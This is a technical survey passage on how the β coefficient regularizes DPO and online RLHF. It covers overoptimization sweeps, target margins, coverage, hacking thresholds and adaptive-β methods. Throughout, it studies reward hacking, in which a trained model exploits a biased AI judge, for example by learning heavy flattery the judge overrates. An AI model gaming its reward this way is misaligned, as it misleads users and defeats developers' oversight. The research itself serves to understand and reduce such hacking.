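IPO's margins are smaller in every row, so the same β restrains IPO far more than DPO. Comparing the two at equal β therefore partly measures this difference in scale. Some papers also define the IPO loss as (β·Δ − 1)², which doubles the target to 1/β.

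*SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes setting β separately for each pair, based on how reliable the label is and what kind of preference it expresses. This can reduce the target margin for doubtful labels, but if nothing in the data contradicts a label, the best-fitting margin is still infinite at any finite β.

### Labels from an AI judge

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define p as the share of people who would prefer y_w, so the randomness in a label comes from the choice of rater. When a single AI model labels every pair, that source of randomness disappears. If the model also always gives the same verdict for the same pair, every p is 0 or 1.

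Human raters are much less uniform. Rafailov and colleagues found that two people comparing summaries agreed 65% of the time when the summaries came from two good models, and 87% of the time when one model was clearly worse. If all pairs within each comparison were equally difficult, these rates would correspond to p = 77% and p = 93%, and to target margins of 12 and 26 nats at β = 0.1. With a perfectly repeatable judge, the same pairs would have no finite target margin.

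The difference matters most for small biases. Suppose an AI judge adds half a point for a compliment and always picks the response with the higher total. Between two otherwise equal responses, it picks the flattering one every time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would pick it 62% of the time. From that pair alone, DPO can't distinguish a half-point bias from a ten-point one. In a varied dataset, differences in quality decide many comparisons, and the compliment decides only the close ones. The labels then look noisy to a model that can't judge quality well, which keeps the margin for flattery finite, as in the example of the 100 pairs.

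Labels from real AI judges also have some randomness. A developer may sample the verdicts, and many judges favor the response in a particular position. If the developer shuffles the order, a judge that always picks the first of two similar responses labels those pairs almost at random, and their target margin falls toward zero. A developer can also collect several verdicts in both orders and train on the proportion of wins instead of a single verdict, which gives a finite target whenever the verdicts differ.

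In one of the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive movie reviews. The judge was a sentiment classifier, and they labeled each pair by comparing its scores, so the same pair would always receive the same label. They ran DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and it reached higher rewards at each level of KL divergence than the other methods they tested. Perfectly consistent labels therefore don't ruin DPO in a training run of ordinary length. But the classifier was also the gold reward, so this judge had no errors to exploit. The researchers also measured each run every 100 steps, so the plotted divergences reflect the length of training as well as β.

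### The 2024 sweep of beta values

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for DPO's counterpart to Gao and colleagues' experiment. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. For each size, they tried seven values of β with three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss, max(0, 1 − β·Δ), stops pushing the margin Δ up once it reaches 1/β but doesn't pull it back if it goes further.

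Each run made one pass through the data. The researchers measured the KL divergence on 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. GPT-4's verdicts served as the gold reward, and people supplied the training labels.

With all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for gold reward fitted these curves too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well, so the fit is evidence that the win rate rises and then falls, not that it follows that particular formula.

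With small values of β, which allow more drift from the reference model, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse as the divergence kept rising. That quarter is about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers saved only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the timing of each peak is approximate.

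IPO ended at lower divergences than DPO and SLiC under the same constraint and was less prone to overoptimization. This agrees with the argument for a finite target, but SLiC performed much like DPO although it also has no incentive to push a margin beyond 1/β, even when the labels are unanimous. Infinite targets therefore can't fully explain the decline. Unlike the other two losses, IPO's loss rises again when a margin becomes too wide, but IPO still did not remove the hump in general.

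Model size had a large effect on overoptimization. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger models, won less often and began to deteriorate almost immediately. With the IPO loss, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization. A β tuned on a small model may therefore be stricter than a large model needs.

A developer who watches only the usual training statistics could train well past the peak in win rate. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

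The experiment doesn't show which features the models exploited, though the decline persisted after a correction for length. GPT-4 is also an imperfect gold reward. Rafailov and colleagues found in the original DPO paper that, when given a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw similar curves on a second dataset, Anthropic's dialogue data, when they trained Gemma2-2b with DPO and SLiC.

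### Learning rate and training length

Unlike an online run with a KL penalty, DPO has no balance point for preference labels that no other labels in the data contradict. The model's final divergence from the reference model therefore depends on when training stops and how fast the model was changing. In the 2024 sweep, the KL divergence rose almost continuously during the single pass over the data.

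β also affects how fast the margin moves toward its target. The gradient of the loss contains β as a multiplier, and at the start of training, when Δ = 0, the gradient with respect to the margin has size β/2. Halving β therefore doubles the target margin but halves the initial gradient. Kruzhilov measured the initial gradients of Qwen3-4B over a twentyfold range of β and found them proportional to β to within about 2%.

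At a fixed learning rate, a smaller β can therefore produce less drift. Kruzhilov trained this model on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence reached 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest values the model hardly moved. He explains this by assuming that training effectively stops when the gradient for a pair falls below some small threshold t. The margin at that point is

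Δ = log(β/t − 1)/β, if β is greater than 2t.

If β is smaller than 2t, the gradient starts below the threshold t and the model does not change. The margin is widest when β is about 4.6t and shrinks as β increases further. The threshold fitted to his runs was about 0.0006, which puts the widest margin near β = 0.003.

This formula also shows how β keeps some of its effect when the labels are unanimous. With t = 0.0006, the margin stops growing at about 51 nats for β = 0.1 and 13 nats for β = 0.5. These numbers are a rough guide, since Kruzhilov, in a single-author preprint, matched the shape of the curve and fitted its height separately. He notes that adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients, partly hide the effect until β is very small. That may be why the 2024 sweep, which used the adaptive optimizer RMSProp, found a clear relationship between β and the final divergence.

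The DPO loss doesn't show how far a model has drifted. It depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so a run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov reports runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differ several-fold. A developer has to measure the divergence on responses sampled from the trained model.

### Larger models and later sweeps

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers newer and larger models, but none of the studies described here repeats the full comparison of three losses. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained over a grid of learning rates and β values. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons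 with the worst. The best setting improved on the supervised fine-tuned model by 176 points, while the worst settings scored below it.

Bad settings can therefore more than cancel the gains from DPO. This fits the 2024 results, but Mahadik and colleagues ranked their runs by benchmark scores rather than KL divergence, so overoptimization is only one possible reason for the poor runs. They found that good settings didn't transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. The best learning rate generally fell as model size increased, except between the two smallest models. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss worked poorly, and at 0.6 billion parameters that run had the worst chat benchmark results. Short runs were a more useful guide, because the ranking of settings after 20–30% of training gave a fair indication of the final ranking.

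A small β isn't harmful in itself. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found no hump using online DPO, in which the model writes new pairs during training and a judge, here a language model, labels them. The smallest β tried, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating. In the runs with KL records, the peak rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, while the recorded divergence, which was smoothed before it was saved, rose from 0.061 to 0.887. The paper doesn't claim to have found a safe limit. The runs may have ended before the rating began to fall, or fresh labels may have postponed the fall, because the judge keeps comparing responses that the current model writes.

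Other methods change the KL penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares ordinary DPO with two of them on Anthropic's dialogue data. TR-DPO updates the reference model, and ε-DPO adjusts the strength of the penalty separately for each training pair. Over a range of β values, TR-DPO drifted further than the other two and always performed worse than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence.

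## Whether the same beta restrains both methods equally

DPO and online reinforcement learning start from the same objective, so under ideal conditions β = 0.1 restrains a model equally in both. Real training never fully meets those conditions, so the restraint can differ.

### The ideal case

Suppose a developer has unlimited labels covering every possible response, and networks flexible enough to represent any reward function and any policy (the probabilities a model gives to its responses). Reward-model training and DPO then minimize the same loss, with DPO's implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. They arrive at the same gaps between responses, and at the same β each gap changes the odds by the same factor. For a pair in which a share *a* of raters prefers y_w, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give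 the best policy under either method as

π(y_w)/π(y_l) = (π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))·(a/(1 − a))^(1/β).

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, both methods maximize gold reward minus β times the KL divergence. The proof assumes that the preference labels reflect the gold reward. If the labels come from a biased judge, the same argument shows that both methods maximize the same objective with the proxy reward in place of the gold reward.

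Both methods therefore amplify a bias in the labels by the same amount. In the compliment example, either method at β = 0.1 raises the share of flattering responses from 20% to 97%.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), summarizing work by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, notes that the equivalence assumes the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the judge's preferences are circular, as in the earlier example, fully flexible versions of both methods still produce the same policy, but that policy doesn't match the judge's preferences.

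Trained models can be far from this shared optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response in a pair at least as much probability as the other response, after adjusting for length. On one validation set, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with DPO did so for 54% of pairs, and Llama 2 7B Chat, trained with RLHF, did so for 53%. Perfect optimization would have given 98% and 97% at the median of the β values they considered. Part of the gap may exist because the models were trained on other preference data.

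Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires a good reference model. Their condition fails when the reference model favors the rejected response so strongly that the optimal policy still favors it. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response y_l as the preferred response y_w, the reward for y_w is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of y_w by exp(5), about 148, so y_l is still almost seven times as likely as y_w.

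But the paper's equations give this policy as the optimum for both methods, so the condition concerns which response ranks higher and doesn't distinguish DPO from online reinforcement learning. The example does show that, in both methods, a β large enough to restrain a bias can also preserve a wrong ranking from the reference model.

### The units of the two betas

Online reinforcement learning can use scores in any units, so if a developer multiplies every score by ten, β_RL must also increase tenfold to give the same policy.

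β_DPO needs no adjustment as long as the labels stay the same. A developer who labels pairs by picking the higher-scoring response gets the same labels from the enlarged scores. One who samples each label with probability σ(score gap) does not. The enlarged scores turn a 62% preference into a 99.3% preference, and β_DPO would then have to rise tenfold too.

If the reward model's scores equal the labels' log-odds multiplied by s, a penalty coefficient of β_RL corresponds to a β_DPO of β_RL/s. Suppose the scores are initially in log-odds with a standard deviation of 4, and the developer standardizes them by dividing by 4. Then s is 1/4, and β_RL = 0.1 has the effect of β_DPO = 0.4.

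*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes clipping and normalizing rewards as standard practice in online training. Clipping has no single conversion factor, because it shrinks some gaps between scores and leaves others unchanged. If rewards are divided by a running standard deviation, the factor changes during training. For example, if the spread of the scores halves because the model's answers have become more alike, normalization doubles the remaining gaps, which has the same effect as halving β_RL.

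Using the same β in two papers therefore doesn't mean the models were restrained equally. In the InstructGPT experiments, the best penalty coefficients were around 0.01 to 0.02, while DPO runs often use a β of 0.1, but that doesn't mean DPO restrained its models five or ten times as much. It is fairer to compare the KL divergence that each trained model reaches on its own responses.

### Limited models and limited data

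Real networks can't represent every reward function or every policy. Shi and colleagues work out which method this limitation harms more, using the same β for both and still assuming unlimited data.

If the reward model can represent the gold reward but the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, online reinforcement learning matches or outperforms DPO. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest penalized reward among those the network can represent, while DPO picks the one whose implicit rewards best predict the labels, which may have a lower penalized reward.

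If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well because it doesn't use one. This can happen when the reward model is much smaller than the model it trains. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model. If both networks are limited in exactly corresponding ways, the two methods perform equally well. Otherwise, the result depends on the quality of the explicit and implicit rewards.

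The two methods can also differ when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward learner restricted to a few features achieves roughly k·log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are 1,000 and 69, ignoring constants. The comparison favors online reinforcement learning by assuming this restriction, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't impose.

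These differences matter for judge bias because two runs with the same labels and β can amplify different errors if one method estimates the reward less accurately.

### Where each method measures drift

In online reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to a new kind of answer as soon as the model samples it. The DPO loss includes only the labeled pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the DPO and IPO losses therefore control the ratio between the probabilities of two labeled responses without keeping either probability close to its reference value.

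Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of beta values, give a small example. A prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two labels: y₁ beats y₂, and y₂ beats y₁. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Compare two policies:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives only the responses in the data.
- (0, 0, 1), which gives only the response that nobody labeled.

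Both policies treat y₁ and y₂ alike, so the margin Δ is zero for both labels and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, per label. (The log ratios are undefined when probabilities are exactly zero, but a policy such as (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) has the same loss.) Because β only multiplies Δ, the losses are equal at every β, but the policies' KL divergences are 0.02 and 3.9 nats.

The contradictory labels only simplify the arithmetic. If y₁ won 62% of the comparisons, the loss would determine the ratio of y₁ to y₂, but the share of y₃ could still be anything below 100%.

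Training may not reach both policies, even though their loss is equal. In this example, a model that starts at the reference policy already has the lowest possible loss, and its average gradient is zero. To see where training leads, the researchers built a decision tree with 27 paths, each made of three choices among three options. They trained a small recurrent network on three demonstration paths, then on a single preference between two of them. They did this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

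All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them, and the trend was similar at every β. In some runs, the chosen path also lost much of its probability. The results were noisy, and one DPO run kept a good deal of probability on the chosen path. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the scarcity of data, so the experiment shows that DPO can behave this way but not how often it does with a language model.

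Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, found a similar shift in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. Their network initially assigned a probability of 12% to each of the other eight. During DPO training, the chosen responses first became more likely, then lost probability to the two unseen responses.

Yan and colleagues explain this by the gradients. As a rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient with respect to that probability becomes much larger than the gradient for the chosen response. Training then mainly suppresses rejected responses, which also makes chosen responses with similar wording less likely, and the lost probability shifts to other responses. They report that reward-model training doesn't show these effects, which makes sense because a reward model's scores don't have to add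 up to one.

A shift toward unseen responses can also be useful. Song and colleagues describe three responses by two features: y₁ is (1, 0), y₂ is (½, ½) and y₃ is (0, 1). The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose the data compare only y₁ and y₂, and y₂ wins. Fitting that label moves weight from the first feature to the second, which y₃ has most of. If one unit of weight moves, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labeled responses are now less likely, and if y₃ is the best answer, the model has improved. But if the second feature is flattery, the judge preferred a mildly flattering response, and the model now mostly gives a heavily flattering one that the judge never evaluated.

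### Coverage and the KL divergence

*Coverage* is how well the training responses represent those the trained model will produce. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the labeled responses. Their strongest condition, global coverage, puts one finite limit on the density ratio of every response under every possible policy.

They prove that without global coverage, DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence even if its implicit rewards are accurate for the reference model's responses. Suppose the reference model generates only y₁ and y₂, never y₃, and DPO's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each response has exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to y₃, and because the reference model never generates y₃, the divergence is infinite.

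A language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the divergence is finite, but it can be large. If y₁ and y₂ are equally good and the reference model's probability for y₃ is exp(−100), an error of 0.01 in the implicit rewards causes a divergence of about 9 nats. An error that small would be hard to detect on held-out pairs.

Online reinforcement learning has a limit that doesn't require global coverage. Suppose all the reward model's scores lie between −M and M. The reference model pays no penalty, so the trained model can have a higher penalized reward only if its gain in average score exceeds its penalty. That gain is at most 2M, which gives

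KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2M/β_RL.

The limit holds for the optimal policy and for any other policy whose penalized reward is at least as high as the reference model's, but it can be loose. In the compliment example, the scores differ by 0.5, so centering them gives M = 0.25. At β_RL = 0.1, the limit is 5 nats, but the actual divergence is 1.45 nats. DPO has no corresponding limit because nothing bounds its implicit reward the way clipping bounds a reward model's scores.

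Song and colleagues tested a remedy called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is computed on responses sampled from the current model, which need no labels. The researchers trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, with three random seeds per setting, and used GPT-4 to compare the results.

| Model size | Method | KL divergence | Win rate |
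| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

One would expect an added penalty to lower divergence. The higher win rates are more informative because they suggest that some of DPO's drift was harmful, though at the smaller model size the gain is less than twice the standard deviation across seeds. HyPO also limited divergence better than DPO when the researchers trained the larger model for five passes over the data. HyPO's win rates remained below published results for PPO.

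### Errors that the online penalty leaves in place

The problem in the three-response example can also occur online, because a reward model learns from limited pairs too. The two contradictory labels give y₁ and y₂ equal scores but don't determine the score of y₃. Suppose the reward model overrates y₃ by 0.85 points. With the same reference model, which gives y₃ a probability of 2%, the optimal policy produces y₃ 99% of the time at β_RL = 0.1 and 4.6% of the time at β_RL = 1. The larger coefficient greatly reduces the damage, but the score of y₃ is still 0.85 points too high.

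Rafailov and colleagues note that the reward model keeps scoring new responses during online training. This also gives the model being trained more opportunities to find such errors. DPO's implicit reward can be just as wrong about responses outside the data.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that KL regularization is too weak for both methods. They want a guarantee that the trained model will do about as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. They cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that, for a simplified class of models, the guarantees for PPO and DPO depend on how well the data cover every candidate policy.

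This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who prove that online reinforcement learning needs only coverage of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. But their guarantee weakens as the largest density ratio among those policies grows. Even with a KL divergence under 2 nats, a response that makes up 10% of the trained model's output can be exp(20), or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty can't provide the stronger guarantee. Huang and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence instead, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily.

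For training on a fixed set of labels, the limits compare as follows.

| Quantity | β_RL | β_DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence on the model's own responses | At most 2M/β_RL if all scores lie between −M and M | No general limit without global coverage |
| Difference in log density ratio between two labeled responses | Score gap divided by β_RL at the optimum | Target of the label's log-odds divided by β_DPO, which is infinite for unanimous labels |
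| Probability of responses outside the data | Depends on their scores and reference probabilities | No direct limit in the loss |
| Reward error of a response | No limit | No limit |

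## How strong the regularization should be

Neither β_RL nor β_DPO corrects the judge's errors, so choosing a value is a trade-off. Regularization that is too strong keeps the trained model so close to the reference model that it learns little of what the judge gets right, while regularization that is too weak lets the model amplify the judge's errors. The best strength is the point where further optimization would stop raising the gold reward.

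### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the *hacking threshold*. They study it mainly with best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence is log n − 1 + 1/n.

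They give an artificial example in which the judge ranks responses correctly up to about the 92nd percentile of its scores. Above that, a higher score means lower quality. Gold reward has a maximum of 1, and proxy reward is the response's percentile. Their formulas give these averages:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
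| 12 | 1.57 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 39 | 2.69 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 156 | 4.06 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The developer gives up real quality by stopping at n = 4. At n = 156, the selected responses are on average no better than the reference model's, though their proxy reward is almost perfect.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as optimization gets stronger, the average of any bounded gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Their theorem's main condition is that any increase in strength multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with the response's score. Best-of-n meets this condition, and so does π_opt as β falls. The theorem therefore covers the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but not an actual PPO or DPO run.

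That conclusion is too broad. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 10th and 20th percentiles of the judge's scores and between the 90th and 95th, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward under best-of-n is 0.15 at n = 1, 0.12 at n = 2, 0.26 at n = 14 and 0.07 at n = 50, so it falls, rises and falls again. The conclusion does hold if gold reward changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises. Gold reward then crosses any given level at most twice, and averaging it over the best-of-n score distributions can't add crossings.

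If quality has a single peak, a developer can increase the strength step by step and stop when an independent measure of quality starts to fall. In the example with two turning points, a developer following this rule would stop almost immediately and miss the much better result at n = 14.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these ideas in two experiments. In the first, a Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's scores served as the gold reward, and the team built faulty judges by reversing the ranking of the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of summaries. Gold reward rose with n and then fell. The researchers also tried soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Even when the judge misranked only the top 5%, a well-chosen β gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

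The second experiment used reward models trained in the usual way. A larger reward model labeled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on these labels, adding 25% label noise in some runs. They applied the proxies to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Gold reward peaked and fell more visibly when the data were scarce or noisy. In some runs it fell from the start, so the unmodified reference model was the best choice. In a few others it stayed flat or declined before rising suddenly at large n, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later gain.

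Locating the peak requires gold scores. The researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes the proxy and gold scores of a sample of responses and solves for the strength at which the slope of average gold reward is zero. They suggest getting the gold scores from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use, and calibrating once.

The condition for the peak has a simple form for π_opt:

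change in average gold reward per unit of 1/β = covariance of gold and proxy reward over the responses of π_opt.

Gold reward peaks when this covariance falls from positive to zero, which is when the judge's score stops predicting quality among the responses the model now gives. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar condition for soft best-of-n. The judge's accuracy on the reference model's responses therefore doesn't show how far to optimize.

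### How the KL budget depends on the amount of data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* works out how much more in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p represents how far labels collected for some prompts help with others. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or which responses will suit the prompt, and a KL budget of K nats. The gain in gold reward over the reference model then satisfies

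gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit is the smaller of the two terms, which is the budget K when data is plentiful and the information in the labels when the budget is large.

The proof treats the two terms separately. For the budget, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under a distribution P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P describe the trained model's choices and Q the reference model's, and let f be t·(gold reward − mean), for any positive t. The reference model chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

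t·gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The proof derives the data term by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an unlabeled response gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed that of the best labeled response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM labeled responses suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log N) on average. The extra 1 in log(1 + 2pM) allows for choosing an unlabeled response, with a gain of zero.

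With M = 300,000 and p = 1, the data term is log(600,001), or 13.3 nats, and the gain is at most 5.2σ. Doubling the data adds log 2, about 0.7 nats, which raises the limit on the gain by less than 3%. p = 1 is an overestimate, because it treats every labeled response as a possible answer to every prompt. At p = 0.001, the data term is 6.4 nats.

These are upper limits. The paper also constructs a policy whose gain grows in the same way, but with a data term of log(p√(2M)), which is only 6.65 nats for M = 300,000 and p = 1. The construction compares each of 774 responses with all the others, so it ranks them thoroughly but covers far fewer than 600,000 responses. Even in this idealized setting, the budget that the data might support is twice the budget that the construction shows they can support.

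The formula also doesn't predict that gold reward will fall, because its limit is flat once K exceeds the data term. The construction's proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the labels, so average proxy and gold reward are equal for every policy, and an oversized budget does no harm. Gao and colleagues' curve does fall, because trained reward models estimate gold reward less accurately.

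### The experiment behind the data formula

The paper tests the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron, as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They varied the number of comparisons by adding prompts, so the experiment measures the benefit of labeling pairs for new prompts rather than more pairs for the same prompts.

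They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used best-of-n, which reaches a KL divergence of about 8 nats at n = 8,192, and also reweighted the responses using the formula for π_opt. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength, then fitted a + b·√(log M) to these peaks. The fit explained 97–99% of the variance (R²) with noiseless labels and 95–96% with noisy ones. A fit proportional to M explained only about half.

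The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted about equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The experiment used gold scores to find each peak. The fits describe the peak's height, so a developer can't use them to calculate the right KL budget from M. The researchers didn't train a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as future work.

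For judge bias, the crucial assumption is that the labels come from the gold reward. Even the noisy labels did, because the researchers drew them at random with probabilities set by the gold scores. About a third of them differed from the noiseless labels, but random errors like these average out as the data grow.

More labels teach a model a systematic bias more precisely instead of averaging it out. Suppose a developer uses the judge that adds half a point for a compliment to estimate the value of a compliment from pairs of otherwise equal responses. The true value is zero. After 100 comparisons, the estimate is about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02, but the estimate still centers on 0.5.

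The theorem still applies if the judge's score replaces the gold reward throughout, but it then limits the gain in the judge's score, including any gain from compliments. A large M therefore doesn't justify a large KL budget unless the developer has separate evidence that the judge is sound.

### Varying beta by batch or by example

DPO uses one β for the whole dataset, though some pairs are more informative than others. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best β depends on the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. They used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which the two responses are often similar. They also made a second dataset with a wider gap by replacing the rejected responses with ones from a small supervised fine-tuned model. On the similar pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 42% to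 33%. On the pairs with a wider gap, a larger β tended to help.

Their method adjusts β for each batch of training pairs:

batch β = β₀·[1 + α·(m − m₀)],

where β₀ is the starting value, m is the batch's average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses, m₀ is a running average of m, and α sets the sensitivity. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose gap is 1 above average gets β = 0.15. The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, favoring pairs whose gap is close to the average.

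With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the full method raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%, while adjusting β alone raised it to 55.2%. In a 410-million-parameter model, most of the gain came from the filtering. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, ordinary DPO won 29% of comparisons, setting β for each batch won 35%, and setting it for each pair won 17%. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor per-pair result to outliers receiving extreme values of β.

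The ε-DPO method from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* does set β for each pair, but uses a different test. It estimates how the current model would behave if trained with a slightly smaller or larger β, by extrapolating from the outputs of the current and reference models. If either value would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, the method uses that value for the pair. If neither gives a consistent improvement, β stays the same.

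In practice, ε-DPO does the opposite of β-DPO and gives a larger β to pairs with a small implicit reward gap, on the reasoning that a larger β strengthens the gradient for examples that confuse the model. Both methods beat ordinary DPO in their own tests, which makes it doubtful that the gap is a reliable sign of a pair's quality. The gap also can't separate quality from features the judge favors, since a model may have a large gap on a pair just because flattery is easy to recognize.

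The ranking of methods also depends on whether the evaluation corrects for response length. With the correction, ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 using Llama-3-Instruct, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and at most 43.5% for TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. Without the correction, TR-DPO came first with 47.2% and ε-DPO had 44.9%. The figures for β-DPO and TR-DPO come from their own papers. AI judges made all these comparisons, so part of the gains may come from features the judges overrate.

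A later method, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), uses a separate reward model for finer control. But if that reward model shares the labels' bias, the method may treat a biased label as reliable.

A larger β is usually read as stronger regularization, but *SP^2DPO* and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) both describe it as stronger preference optimization. Each reading describes part of the loss, because a larger β increases the initial gradient but reduces the target margin. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same optimum as DPO but in which β no longer multiplies the size of the updates, so developers can tune β separately from the learning rate.

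*The Viscosity of Logic* also found that two training runs that reached the same final β by different paths produced measurably different models. If that holds more widely, the final β of an adaptive run doesn't determine how far the model has drifted.

### Choosing the strength by an independent evaluation

The simplest way to choose β would be to train at several values and keep the model that the training judge scores highest. This always favors weak regularization. For π_opt, the rule for proxy reward is

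change in average proxy reward per unit of 1/β = variance of proxy reward over the responses of π_opt.

The judge's average score keeps rising as β falls, because the variance of its scores is never negative. Gold reward stops rising once its covariance with the judge's score reaches zero. Among ideally trained models, the one with the smallest β would therefore get the highest average score from the judge. Subtracting the KL penalty before comparing the models doesn't help, because each run's penalty uses its own β, and the best achievable penalized reward also rises as β falls.

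DPO has the same problem. A developer might choose β by how well the implicit reward predicts held-out labels, but if the biased judge also supplied those labels, a model that has learned to prefer flattery will score higher for it. The hump-shaped DPO curves described earlier were detected only because GPT-4, which had not supplied the labels, compared the summaries.

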